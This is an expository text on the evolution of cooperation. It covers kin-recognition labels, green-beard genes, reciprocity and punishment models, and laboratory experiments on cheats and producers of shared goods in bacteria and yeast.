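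Strangers also gain by passing for relatives, as cuckoos do in other birds' nests. An inherited label, such as a scent, would be harder to imitate if it came in many varieties. But the biologist Ross Crozier argued in 1986 that recognition by such labels tends to eliminate the variety it depends on. Suppose 70% of animals have one label and 30% have another, they meet at random, and two animals with the same label help each other and gain 2 units each. An animal with the common label then gains 1.4 units per encounter on average (0.7 × 2), while one with the rare label gains 0.6. The common label spreads until every animal has it, and then it no longer distinguishes relatives from strangers.

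Crozier concluded that some other kind of selection must keep labels varied. Disease is a plausible source of that selection, because parasites adapt to common immune genes, which gives rare ones an advantage. If Crozier is right, a species can recognise kin by inherited labels only where something unrelated to helping keeps those labels varied.

### Green-beard genes

In principle, a gene could direct help to copies of itself regardless of family ties. Dawkins's example is a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. He called it improbable because a single gene would have to produce the label, detect it in others and direct help to them. It would also be vulnerable to cheating, since a mutant that grew the beard but never helped would receive the benefits and give up nothing.

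Biologists have since found genes that come close. In the red fire ant, for instance, workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, Wu and Han (2026) describe a candidate that involves helping, *gsf2*. It makes a surface protein that sticks to a sugar on other cells, so the cells form clumps. Acid turns the gene on, and clumped cells survive acid better.

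To measure the cost, Wu and Han compared a strain in which they could switch the gene on with a strain that lacked it. Without acid, cells with the gene switched on grew more slowly. When the researchers mixed the two strains in equal numbers, carriers made up more than 80% of the cells in clumps after 36 hours, but less than 20% of the free-floating cells. When they added one non-carrier to every hundred carriers, the non-carriers stayed at about 1% in ordinary conditions and declined in acid.

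The label is hard to fake because the same sticky protein serves as the label, detects it and provides the help. A cell that stopped making the protein would lose all three functions. The machinery cost is therefore hard to separate from the production cost, and the acid trigger limits both to times when clumping is useful.

The sorting is imperfect, though. Wu and Han saw many non-carriers in clumps formed by the unmodified strain, and these free-riders reduced the carriers' numbers. It is also doubtful whether the behaviour is altruism by the strict lifetime measure, because carriers grew faster in acid and reached higher densities than non-carriers, which looks more like mutual benefit. The best argument for altruism is that cells on the outside of a clump may die while shielding those inside. Eight of 36 natural strains from around the world have a broken copy of the gene, so many yeasts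 evidently manage without it.

### Tit-for-tat and its threshold

Animals can help selectively without relying on kinship or labels if they remember who helped them. This reciprocity is not altruism, but it is the main alternative for unrelated animals, and the memory it requires could explain why it is also uncommon.

The simplest version is tit-for-tat, which means helping a partner in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last. Let *w* be the chance that the same two animals meet for another round. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*). Two reciprocators gain *b* − *c* each in every round, so

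- a reciprocator among reciprocators gains (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*);
- a lone free-rider among reciprocators gains *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards.

The reciprocator does better if *w*, the chance of another round, is greater than *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, *w* must exceed ⅓.

Now suppose that the memory and attention needed for tit-for-tat cost *k* per partnership. The reciprocator's total becomes (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) − *k*, and the condition becomes

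*w* > (*c* + *k*)/(*b* + *k*)

A one-off machinery cost of 1 raises the threshold from ⅓ to ½, and a cost of 1 that recurs in every round raises it to ⅔. If the animal uses the same memory in ten partnerships, each bears only a tenth of the one-off cost, and the threshold is about 35%, barely above ⅓. In the model, reciprocity therefore evolves more easily in animals that have many lasting partners, provided they have the memory and patience for it. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

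Reciprocators can resist free-riders more easily than they can replace them. When *w* is 0.9, reciprocators can spread among free-riders only if they already make up more than 5.6% of the population, because a reciprocator wastes its first act of help on every free-rider it meets. A machinery cost of 1 raises this threshold to 11%.

### How unconditional helpers let free-riders in

Reciprocators that can keep out free-riders still compete with animals that always help. The table gives the actor's average total over a partnership, again with *w* at 0.9 and with a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a machinery cost of 1.

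| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner always helps | Partner is a free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 19 | 19 | −2 |
| **Unconditional helper** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Free-rider** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Among reciprocators, an unconditional helper gets the same help as everyone else but avoids the machinery cost, so it gains 20 instead of 19. Unconditional helpers therefore increase. Once they are common, free-riders can collect up to 30 each and spread quickly. A reciprocator does better than an unconditional helper only while free-riders make up more than a ninth of the population, so reciprocators lose this advantage when they drive free-riders below that level.

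Even with no machinery cost, reciprocators can lose their defences against free-riders by chance. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, describe populations of reciprocators that drift towards forgiving more refusals, because when nobody refuses, forgiving more doesn't lower their payoff. Free-riders return once reciprocators forgive more than a certain share of refusals, which is about 63% when *w* is 0.9 and the benefit is three times the cost. A machinery cost adds a steady push in the same direction.

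*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) models each strategy as a machine and subtracts a fixed amount from its payoff for every internal state it needs. Always refusing to help needs only one state, and the paper proves that with any positive deduction it is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare mutant can spread against it. Cooperative strategies can resist some mutants, but only if they begin with at least one refusal. A strategy that begins by helping and retaliates only when refused never retaliates against its own kind, so a mutant that cannot retaliate receives the same help with a smaller deduction.

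Reciprocity may last without being stable, because stability is a poor guide to where a population spends its time. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) modelled finite populations in which chance and mutation also affect which strategies spread. The populations cycled from free-riders to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional helpers and back to free-riders. They could spend almost all of their time at tit-for-tat, although only free-riding was stable in the strict sense.

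The steps of the cycle can take very different lengths of time. If *k* is small, unconditional helpers have only a slight advantage over reciprocators, so most such mutants die out by chance. Free-riders have a large advantage over unconditional helpers and replace them quickly. In a small population of free-riders, a few reciprocators can pass the starting threshold by chance. Van Veelen and García also found in simulations that populations regularly escaped from free-riding when the cost of complexity was low. In these models, reciprocity is fragile but possibly common if the machinery cost is small, and rare if it is large.

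### How much memory is enough

Glynatsi and colleagues examined a different demand on memory. In their model, individuals imitate the strategies of others who seem to be doing well, so they need to remember each strategy's payoffs. Most models assume that individuals know the average payoff over every round with every partner. The researchers compared this assumption with one in which individuals know only the payoff from the last round.

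| | Cooperation with full payoff memory | Cooperation with one remembered payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit 3 times the cost** | 52% | 37% |
| **Benefit 10 times the cost** | 98% | 51% |

Short memory favours free-riders because a free-rider that has just exploited a partner has a higher payoff from that round than any reciprocator, and others copy it. But remembering two or three payoffs brought cooperation close to its level with full memory. Most of the advantage therefore comes from a very modest ability, which counts against the idea that reciprocity needs an exceptional brain. The result has limited bearing on most animals, because where offspring inherit their strategies, the more successful strategies spread by selection without any animal remembering payoffs. The model also includes no cost of memory, so it doesn't show whether even two or three payoffs would be worth remembering.

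### The cost of knowing a reputation

Animals that rarely meet the same partner again might instead help those that have helped others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, derive how often pairs must meet for this to work. In a population of 50, with a benefit three times the cost and observers who misjudge 1% of acts, indirect reciprocity requires only about a 1% chance of meeting the same partner again, while tit-for-tat requires 33%. If observers misjudge a third of acts, indirect reciprocity loses this advantage.

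Someone also has to watch how others behave and pass on the information. Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, added a cost for doing this. An observer's reports help others decide whom to help but do not affect the observer's own reputation, so an individual that never reports gets just as much help and avoids the cost. Reporting therefore disappears, and cooperation then disappears too, however large the benefit of helping and whatever rule the population uses to judge behaviour.

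Suzuki and Kimura confirmed this in simulations of 200 individuals over 1,000 generations. A reporting cost of only 1% of the benefit of help prevented cooperation from evolving. They then added second observers who could damage the reputation of anyone who failed to report, but cooperation evolved only if these second observers bore no cost themselves.

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* adds an earlier stage that identifies individuals who avoid the cost of assessment, which makes cooperation stable under two of the leading rules for judging reputations. The result with second observers suggests that this solution depends heavily on who bears the cost of the extra stage. Suzuki and Kimura allow that reporting might survive if reporters lived in the same groups and so benefited from each other's reports. This would be a form of assortment,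 which altruism also needs in the simpler models.

A much less demanding rule is to help anyone after receiving help from anyone. Stojkoski (2020), in *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity on complex networks*, notes that this needs no record of partners, only an internal state such as being well fed. But a favour may pass through many strangers before any of it returns to the animal that began it. The equations of Pal and colleagues imply that, in a population of 50 with a benefit three times the cost and a 99% chance of meeting again, individuals using this rule can forgive only about 4% of refusals before free-riding becomes advantageous, compared with 66% for those using direct reciprocity. In simulations of large populations, this rule on its own led to free-riding. An animal using it may therefore lose more to exploitation than it saves by not tracking partners.

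### Who pays for punishment

Punishment seems to offer another defence, because it can make free-riding unprofitable even if free-riders still receive help. Suppose that helping costs 1, and that a punisher can give up 0.5 to make a free-rider lose 1.5. If everyone punishes, a free-rider saves 1 by not helping but loses 1.5.

But punishment is itself a public good, and a helper that never punishes avoids its cost of 0.5. In this second-order free-rider problem, as Suzuki and Kimura describe it, helpers that do not punish usually replace those that do, and ordinary free-riders then replace the helpers. When free-riders are rare, punishers lose little. If 1% of encounters are with free-riders, punishing costs an average of 0.005 per encounter. But punishers must still watch others and remember what they did, and the cost of doing so does not fall in the same way.

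*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) compares two strategies in a large population that mixes at random. Both help individuals with a good reputation and punish those with a bad one. The standard strategy, strong reciprocity, does nothing else, and it eliminates free-riders if it is common enough at the start. Unconditional helpers, who avoid the remaining machinery cost, then take over, and free-riders return. Any machinery cost, however small, therefore leaves a population of only free-riders.

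In the integrated strategy, individuals who receive help also help whoever they meet next. This wastes some help on free-riders, so they never disappear. With a benefit of 3 and the other costs as above, the population settles at about 70% reciprocators and 30% free-riders if the machinery has no cost. Unconditional helpers cannot invade this mixture. Helping free-riders earns them a bad reputation and punishment, and they always do worse than free-riders because they also bear the cost of helping.

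In Sasaki and Uchida's equations, a machinery cost of 0.1 per round lowers the reciprocators' share to about 64%. Above about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the cost of an act of help, the mixture collapses and only free-riders remain. So the integrated strategy is more robust, but it also fails when the machinery cost is too high. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's reputation without error, and that only individuals who follow the strategy exactly keep a good one. It therefore leaves out the problem of getting individuals to report on others, the step that failed in Suzuki and Kimura's model. Both models were designed with humans in mind, and shared reputations are harder to assume in other species.

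Punishment is easier to explain when the punisher receives enough of the benefit. If an animal gives up 0.5 units to stop a free-rider, and this restores 3 units shared equally among unrelated group members, the punisher gains in a group of fewer than six and loses in a group of more than six. Even in the smaller groups, each animal does best if another does the punishing. Among full siblings, the rest of the benefit goes to the punisher's relatives, so selection can favor punishing in a group of any size if those relatives do not compete with one another.

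## Laboratory experiments on microbes that make shared goods

In the models, whether altruism spreads or dies out depends on the cost of helping and on how much of the benefit reaches other helpers. Both are hard to measure in an animal that lives for years. With microbes, biologists can delete the genes for a shared product from one strain, mix that strain with its parent, and count both a few generations later, which may be the next day. If the two strains are otherwise the same, the difference in their growth is the cost of helping.

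Much of this work uses *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It needs iron, which is often unavailable because it forms insoluble compounds when oxygen is present or because a host's proteins bind it. The bacterium obtains iron by releasing siderophores, which any cell with the matching receptor can use. The most important siderophore in this species is pyoverdine, which makes producers' colonies green on a laboratory plate. Non-producers' colonies are white, so researchers can count both types by eye.

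### How to recognise a cheat

A strain that makes no siderophore may be a cheat, but it may also not need siderophores where it lives, or be unable to use those of its neighbours. To distinguish these cases, biologists grow the strain both alone and mixed with producers. A cheat grows worse than producers when each strain is alone, because it lacks siderophores, but outgrows them in a mixture, where it can use theirs without making its own.

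O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, compared siderophore producers with a strain that lacked the genes for both of the species' siderophores. They added a human protein that binds iron, so that the cells could not easily get iron without siderophores. The producers grew faster when the two strains were cultured separately, but the non-producers grew faster in mixed cultures that began with equal numbers of each.

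Both results are necessary. A strain that fails alone but only grows as fast as producers in a mixture is using their siderophores, but it has no advantage that would make it spread. This is common, for reasons related to the actual burden that making siderophores places on a cell.

### What a cell spends on pyoverdine

In *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, Sexton and Schuster (2017) calculated how much energy bacteria use to make and export pyoverdine. Cells carry energy in the phosphate bonds of a molecule called ATP, and making and exporting one molecule of pyoverdine uses 26 of these bonds. A well-aerated culture can release more than half its dry weight in pyoverdine. The table gives the amounts per gram of dry cells and, for comparison, the energy needed to build the cells.

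| | Energy (millimoles of high-energy phosphate) | Material (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pyoverdine** | 11 | 0.56 |
| **Enzymes that make it** | 0.26 | 0.0066 |
| **The cells themselves** | 72 | 1 |

Making pyoverdine takes about 15% of the ATP needed to build a cell. Building the enzymes that make it takes only about a fortieth as much energy as making the pyoverdine itself.

The figure for the enzymes is rough because Sexton and Schuster had no measurements of how much of each enzyme the cells contain. They assumed that the enzymes' share of the cell's protein equals their genes' share of the genome, about 1.2%. But even if the true share were ten times higher, the enzymes would need only about a quarter of the energy that goes into pyoverdine. The estimate leaves out receptors and the systems that detect iron shortage, though a cell would need some of these even if it relied on its neighbours'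 siderophores.

### Why energy spent is not fitness lost

Sexton and Schuster tested whether a 15% burden on producers lets cheats take over quickly. They used a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows at a steady rate while old medium and cells flow out. Conditions stay nearly constant, and the experimenter chooses which nutrient limits growth. They mixed equal numbers of producers and a strain that lacked *pvdS*, a gene needed to switch on pyoverdine production, and ran the cultures for six days, with a new generation about every three and a half hours. A strong iron-binding chemical kept the non-producers from growing without pyoverdine.

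When glucose, the carbon source, limited growth, bacteria that produced pyoverdine grew 13.8% more slowly than cheats, which did not produce it. That difference is enough to raise cheats from half the population to nearly 90% in three days, and they levelled off at about 95%. When phosphorus limited growth, cheats had no advantage, although producers released similar amounts of pyoverdine.

Pyoverdine consists mostly of carbon and nitrogen. When carbon is the nutrient in shortest supply, a cell that releases pyoverdine loses carbon it could have used to grow. When phosphorus is in shortest supply, the cell has more carbon than it can use for growth, so releasing some does not slow it. Sexton and Schuster had predicted this from a computer model of the bacterium's metabolism. In the model, pyoverdine reduced growth when carbon or nitrogen was limiting. When iron, phosphorus or sulphur was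 limiting, it had no effect until the cells released so much that carbon ran short too. At the release rate measured in the carbon-limited chemostat, the model predicted a 12.4% reduction in growth, close to the 13.8% observed.

Energy use alone would have underestimated the growth that producers lost when carbon was limited and overestimated it when phosphorus was limited. At the measured rates, producers in the carbon-limited chemostat released about 0.24 grams of pyoverdine for each gram of new cells, which took only 6% or 7% of the energy needed to build those cells. Their growth fell by twice that percentage because the lost carbon mattered as well as the energy. In the phosphorus-limited chemostat, a similar use of energy caused no measurable loss of growth. By the strict definition, the same cells releasing the same molecule were altruists only in the carbon-limited chemostat.

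Cells make more siderophores when iron is scarce. But if iron is so scarce that it limits growth, carbon and nitrogen are left over, and in Sexton and Schuster's model the extra siderophores add no cost. This complicates a common expectation. *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities* describes the cost of siderophores as rising when iron becomes scarce, because cells make more of them, so that cheating is most advantageous when siderophores are most useful. That should hold only where iron is scarce enough for cells to need siderophores but carbon or nitrogen, rather than iron, limits growth.

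### Why ordinary cultures give conflicting answers

Most experiments on siderophores use batch cultures, in which the cells grow in a closed tube until the food runs out. Sexton and Schuster tried these first and found no advantage for cheats, whether carbon or phosphorus was limiting. After 25 generations with limited carbon, the cheats' fitness relative to producers was 1.07, where 1 means equal growth, a difference that could be due to chance. With only four cultures, the true value could be between about 0.9 and 1.25, which includes the 1.16 implied by the growth rates in the chemostat. This result alone is therefore weak evidence that cheats gained nothing. But Sexton and Schuster also tried various other batch conditions, some similar to those in published studies, and cheats did not grow faster than producers in any of them.

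O'Brien and colleagues did find an advantage in batch culture. Their non-producer made neither siderophore, so it saved the resources needed for both, while Sexton and Schuster's lacked only pyoverdine. O'Brien and colleagues also used a rich broth containing partly digested protein, so it is hard to tell what limited growth, whereas Sexton and Schuster used a medium of known composition. Sexton and Schuster compared their results with earlier studies and found that cheats had gained in some but not others, that the gains were often small, and that they were smaller when the two strains differed only in their siderophore genes. Some of the cheats in the earlier studies came from cells treated with ultraviolet light, which can also cause other mutations.

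Batch culture may also make the cost of producing pyoverdine hard to detect. Iron probably limits growth until enough pyoverdine has accumulated, and until then production should have no cost. After that, the cells need little new pyoverdine, because each molecule returns to the medium after delivering its iron and can be reused. Producers therefore make less. In a chemostat, the outflow keeps removing pyoverdine, so producers have to keep making it.

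The results therefore don't contradict each other. Cheats can gain in batch culture, but whether they do depends on details of the medium that many experiments did not control. Even casamino acids, a common ingredient, have given different results for pyoverdine depending on the manufacturer.

### Richer food, cheaper help

The cost of helping should fall when food is plentiful if it depends on what else the cell could do with the material. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, tested this with two shared goods.

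The first was a floating mat made by *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a relative of *P. aeruginosa*. In a tube of still broth, cells called wrinkly spreaders produce large amounts of a cellulose-like glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Smooth cells, which arise from them by mutation, make much less glue. Some live in the mat as cheats and weaken it, and others live in the broth below. Brockhurst and colleagues grew four strains of wrinkly spreader for 16 days in broth at five concentrations, from one-eighth to twice the standard. The richer the broth, the larger the proportion of wrinkly spreaders at the end.

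That might have happened because the mat was more useful in rich broth, where a denser population competes harder for oxygen. So the researchers also grew the two types together in shaken tubes, where no mat can form and making the glue is a burden with no benefit. The wrinkly spreaders were still at less of a disadvantage in richer broth, which is good evidence that the burden itself was smaller there.

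For the second shared good, pyoverdine, the researchers let producers compete with cheats at four levels of food, the highest eight times the lowest. Producers again did better relative to cheats when there was more food. Cheats growing alone did no better in the richer medium. If the extra food had supplied usable iron, making pyoverdine less necessary, they would have grown better.

Brockhurst and colleagues attribute the result to diminishing returns, since a cell that already has more food would gain less by putting a little more into its own growth. Sexton and Schuster's work suggests a more specific reason. Adding carbon and nitrogen while keeping iron scarce makes iron more likely to limit growth, and when it does, making pyoverdine doesn't slow the cell's growth. The two explanations make different predictions for other nutrients. For example, adding phosphorus to a phosphorus-limited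 culture could make carbon the limiting nutrient, so that making pyoverdine would slow growth more even though the cells had more food.

### Releasing a product only when it is cheap

A microbe can also restrict its help to times when helping does little to slow its own growth. *P. aeruginosa* does this when it swarms, spreading as a colony over a soft surface. Swarming requires rhamnolipids, soap-like molecules that the cells release to lubricate the surface. *Metabolism and the Evolution of Social Behavior* (Boyle, Monaco and colleagues, 2017) reports that the bacteria can produce rhamnolipids amounting to more than 20% of their own biomass, and that a swarming colony reaches seven times the population of one that cannot swarm. The behaviour looks easy to exploit, because cells that make no rhamnolipids can travel on those of their neighbours.

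Xavier, Kim and Foster (2010), in *A molecular mechanism that stabilizes cooperative secretions in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that cells that don't produce rhamnolipids gained no advantage over the normal strain in swarming colonies. Rhamnolipids contain a lot of carbon but no nitrogen, and the normal strain releases them only when it has more carbon than it can use for growth, a pattern known as metabolic prudence. When Xavier and colleagues altered a strain to release the same rhamnolipids all the time, non-producers quickly outgrew and replaced it.

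The timing depends on population density and the cells' own nutrient supplies. Cells detect density through quorum sensing, releasing small signalling molecules that build up as the population becomes denser. Boyle, Monaco and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of Metabolic and Quorum Sensing Signals Governing the Decision to Cooperate*, tracked the rhamnolipid genes with a fluorescent marker as different nutrients ran out. Cells that ran out of carbon stopped growing at once, while those that ran out of nitrogen but still had carbon in the medium kept growing slowly on internal stores for the rest of the roughly 45-hour observation. The genes were active only in dense populations, and Boyle and colleagues describe them as shutting off immediately when carbon runs low.

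Boyle and colleagues next disrupted this control by deleting *cbrA*, a gene that helps balance carbon and nitrogen in the cell. The altered strain released large amounts of rhamnolipid but hardly swarmed on its own. When they mixed it with non-producers, the non-producers swarmed, multiplied and outcompeted the altered strain, which the researchers called a synthetic altruist. The normal strain also helped non-producers swarm, but lost nothing by doing so.

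They then let six populations of the altruist evolve for a week, washing each colony off its plate every day and using the mixture to start the next. All six were swarming well again by the fourth day. Mutants had replaced the original strain, and all 20 mutants the researchers sequenced had changes affecting either *crc* or *hfq*, which act in the same control system as *cbrA*. In tests of one mutant of each kind, the *hfq* mutant helped non-producers at no cost to itself, while the *crc* mutant still bore part of the cost.

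Deleting *cbrA* also made the cells grow slowly on the nutrients in the plates, so some of the altruist's losses probably had nothing to do with rhamnolipids, and the mutants may have spread mainly because they grew faster. But the comparison with the normal strain does not depend on this. A cell can provide a lot of help without being an altruist if it gives away only what it could not have used.

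Prudence also seems to need little extra machinery. A bacterium has to balance its carbon and nitrogen whether or not it has neighbours, and the control of rhamnolipids relies on systems that already do this. If selection can remove the cost of help so easily, that is another reason, besides exploitation, for costly help to be rare, because the help persists but is no longer altruistic. In *Sharing the sandbox*, Bruger and Waters (2015) expect biologists to find more examples of prudence, though they acknowledge that few had been demonstrated.

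Cells can't always wait for a carbon surplus before they make a shared good. When *P. aeruginosa* feeds on protein, it needs enzymes to obtain carbon, so it releases ones that cut the protein into pieces small enough to absorb. Quorum sensing also controls these enzymes. Bruger and Waters report that mutants that don't respond to the signals make few enzymes and invade populations of producers.

Adenosine and cyanide can both hold these mutants back. Cells digest adenosine internally, and the same signals control its use, so the mutants cannot use it properly. When researchers added it to the medium, fewer mutants evolved. Producers also release cyanide, and some of the mutants lack the defences against it that normal cells switch on in response to the signals. Bruger and Waters doubt that bacteria commonly poison cheats, since doing so takes resources and may harm relatives.

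### Relatedness and the scale of competition

When helping lowers the helper's own fitness, Hamilton's rule requires that enough of the benefit go to other helpers. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) measured this threshold for swarming. They used a strain that releases rhamnolipids in proportion to the amount of arabinose, a sugar, in the plate. Colonies spread best at a moderate dose of arabinose, reaching the edge of a nine-centimetre dish in 24 hours, while a colony of non-producers stayed less than a centimetre wide. At higher doses, the burden of producing rhamnolipids began to outweigh the benefit, and colonies spread less.

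The researchers then mixed the two strains in various proportions. The producers' share fell in every mixture. Colonies with more producers grew larger, but the benefit levelled off once about half the cells were producers. From these measurements, the researchers calculated what would happen if many colonies grew separately, mixed, and founded new colonies. In a population with equal numbers of the two strains, producers increase only if relatedness exceeds 0.53, slightly more than between full siblings. Producers replace non-producers completely only if relatedness exceeds 0.84. If chance determined which cells founded each colony, reaching that level would require an average of 0.65 founding cells per site. Many sites would stay empty, and about seven in ten of the colonies that did form would descend from a single cell.

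These thresholds apply to the altered strain, which cannot adjust its production to its carbon supply. Normal bacteria make this adjustment and can benefit from swarming at much lower relatedness. The thresholds are also extrapolated from colonies founded by about a million cells to colonies founded by one or two, which might behave quite differently.

As in Taylor's model, high relatedness is not enough to favor cooperation if relatives compete mainly with one another. Relatedness and local competition usually rise together in nature, but one laboratory experiment separated them, using the two strains that Brockhurst and colleagues later used to study pyoverdine. Each population consisted of 12 tubes. The researchers started each tube from a single clone for high relatedness and from two clones for low relatedness. To make tubes compete, they mixed the contents of all 12 before choosing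 founders for the next round, so that a tube with more cells supplied more founders. To confine competition to within tubes, they took the same number of founders from each tube, however well it had grown.

All populations began with equal numbers of producers and cheats. After six rounds, or about 42 generations, producers had increased only where high relatedness was combined with competition between tubes, one of the four combinations. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local, as the theory of limited dispersal predicts. Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction together accounted for 94% of the variation in the producers' final share.

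This explains why producers never did better than cheats in Brockhurst and colleagues' own experiment with pyoverdine, although plentiful food reduced the producers' losses. All the competition took place within single cultures, so a culture gained nothing by growing well as a whole.

The same principle affects which kinds of help can spread. In simulations, de Vargas Roditi and colleagues compared swarming with a shared product that only speeds up growth. With the growth product, if colonies have time to fill their space, those with few producers catch up with the rest, and producers lose at any level of relatedness. Swarming avoids this because it gives the colony more space to fill.

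### When cheats cause a collapse

Cheats may also become so common that they destroy what they depend on. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is useful for studying this because a starving population survives by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body, and according to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, only a small minority become hardy spores. The rest die or remain ordinary cells.

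*MyxoEE-2*, from the Velicer laboratory, describes an experiment that Fiegna and Velicer published in 2003. They used three cheating strains, all poor at making the signals that cells exchange as they build a fruiting body. These strains produced few or no spores alone, but among normal cells they used the others' signals and produced more than their share. Each cheat started at 1% of a population and went through five cycles, each with growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation.

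The three fared differently. Cheats and cooperators could coexist over the cycles, because the cheats' advantage depended on how common they were. But cheating could also reduce the number of spores so far that the population crashed, and the cheat could then die out while cooperators survived. A cheat that wins within every fruiting body can therefore eliminate itself if it leaves too few cooperators to make spores with.

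In one population, a descendant of a cheat regained the ability to make spores through a new mutation. The researchers named it Phoenix. It replaced the original cooperators, and the cheat it descended from could not exploit it. This shows that cooperation can recover after an early defeat, but a single chance event can't be used to estimate how often cheats turn back into cooperators.

### Keeping a small share

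Yeast populations are less prone to collapse when they feed on sucrose (table sugar). Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, makes the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose near the cell wall. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that a cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest diffuses away to nearby cells.

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, mixed yeast that produced the enzyme invertase with cheats that lacked the gene for it. In most cases, whichever strain was rare did better, so neither eliminated the other and the two settled into a stable mix.

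The 1% of sugar that a producer keeps matters a great deal when producers are rare. Suppose each producer releases 100 units of sugar, keeps one, and loses the other 99 to a pool that all cells share equally. If 1% of cells are producers, the pool supplies about one unit per cell, so a cheat gets one unit and a producer gets two. If half the cells are producers, a cheat gets 49.5 units and a producer 50.5, an advantage of only 2%. The burden of making invertase could easily outweigh that. The extra unit also adds less to growth when cells already have plenty of sugar, because the benefit of more sugar levels off.

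To vary the cost, the researchers used producers that could not make histidine, an amino acid. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* describes how this let them adjust the producers' fitness between experiments. Changing either the cost of production or the amount of glucose in the medium changed the outcome, as the explanation requires, since cells with another source of glucose have less use for sugar split from sucrose. Because the histidine handicap is artificial, these experiments show what would happen at a given cost but don't measure how much invertase costs a wild yeast.

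Normal yeast also adjusts how much invertase it makes, producing little when glucose is abundant, as it is among other producers, and more when cheats have used the glucose up. Gore and colleagues point out that this is the best response in a game where the rare type does better. A related conference abstract, *Games microbes play*, reports that producers always benefited when the yeast grew in a spatially structured environment instead of a well-mixed one, although some theorists had predicted that structure could harm producers in this type of game.

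Cheats may not be bad for the population. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) report in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that a mixture of the two yeasts can grow better than producers alone. They also note that both types can take up some sucrose whole, so the cheats don't depend entirely on invertase. When a population with cheats thrives, biologists can conclude only that producers are making more than the population needs; the cheats may still harm the producers. Similarly, in the carbon-limited chemostat, the total number of bacteria did not fall, although only 5% of them still made pyoverdine.

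Sexton and Schuster suggest that those last producers may have survived as rare yeast producers do, by keeping a little of what they made. Alternatively, as producers became rarer and pyoverdine scarcer, iron may have replaced carbon as the limiting nutrient, so that making pyoverdine no longer slowed the producers' growth. They did not test either explanation.

### Producers that evolve in response

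In most of these experiments the strains have little time to evolve, so the result depends on how well the original producers cope. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether producers of siderophores could adapt to cheats. They kept 12 populations for about 190 generations, six with cheats and six without. In the populations with cheats, cheats made up 90% of the cells at the start of each round. After each round the researchers removed the cheats with an antibiotic, mixed the producers from six tubes, used single clones to start new tubes, and added fresh cheats. High relatedness among the producers and competition between tubes favoured producers that could grow well despite the cheats.

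At the end of the experiment, producers that had evolved with cheats were fitter than those that had evolved without them, but only when cheats were present. They made less pyoverdine and more pyocyanin, a toxin that can also make iron more soluble. They grew as well on their own as the other producers did, so the change did not seem to make the population less productive.

The researchers suggest that producers had partly replaced pyoverdine, a shared good that cheats could exploit, with pyocyanin. This is plausible but unproven. Some of the decline in pyoverdine had a different cause, because producers that never met a cheat also made less of it than their ancestors. Pyocyanin is also released into the medium, where cheats might evolve to benefit from it. They had no opportunity to do so in this experiment, because the researchers replaced them with the original strain in every round.

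Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, let invertase producers and cheats evolve together. They started six cultures with equal numbers of the two strains and transferred a hundredth of each culture to fresh sucrose medium every day. Producers fell to 30% after one day but had risen to about 70% in all six cultures after 200 generations. In media containing glucose, fructose or both, where neither strain needs invertase, the two remained equal on the first day. Their shares later fluctuated, and producers rose slightly in two of the glucose cultures.

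The evolved producers had extra copies of DNA segments containing genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that carry glucose and fructose into the cell. Three of the six cultures also had an extra copy of the invertase gene. Raj and Saini conclude that the producers were capturing more of the sugar they had split before it could diffuse away. Biologists call this partial privatisation of the shared good. In a mathematical model, producers became more common at equilibrium as the share they kept increased.

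They did not measure how much sugar the cells kept, and other parts of their data complicate the explanation. Producers that evolved alone improved as much as those that evolved with cheats, so the change was probably an adaptation to living on sucrose that happened to protect them. Extra transporters should also help cheats, yet the evolved cheats did no better than their ancestors. In a one-day contest with the original cheats, evolved producers stayed at about 50%, which explains why they stopped losing ground but not why they rose to 70%.

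If the explanation is right, cooperation survived because producers kept more of their sugar, giving less to their neighbours and depending less on those neighbours being producers too. Privatisation, like prudence, can preserve a shared good while making its production less altruistic and more mutually beneficial.

### Engineered strains and artificial media

Nearly all the cheats in these experiments are mutants that researchers made or selected because they could exploit others. In nature, a cheat has to arise by mutation in a single cell, and the mutation must remove the burden of making the shared good without removing the benefit. *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities* notes that non-producing strains of bacteria can evolve within days, so cheats evidently arise easily in some species.

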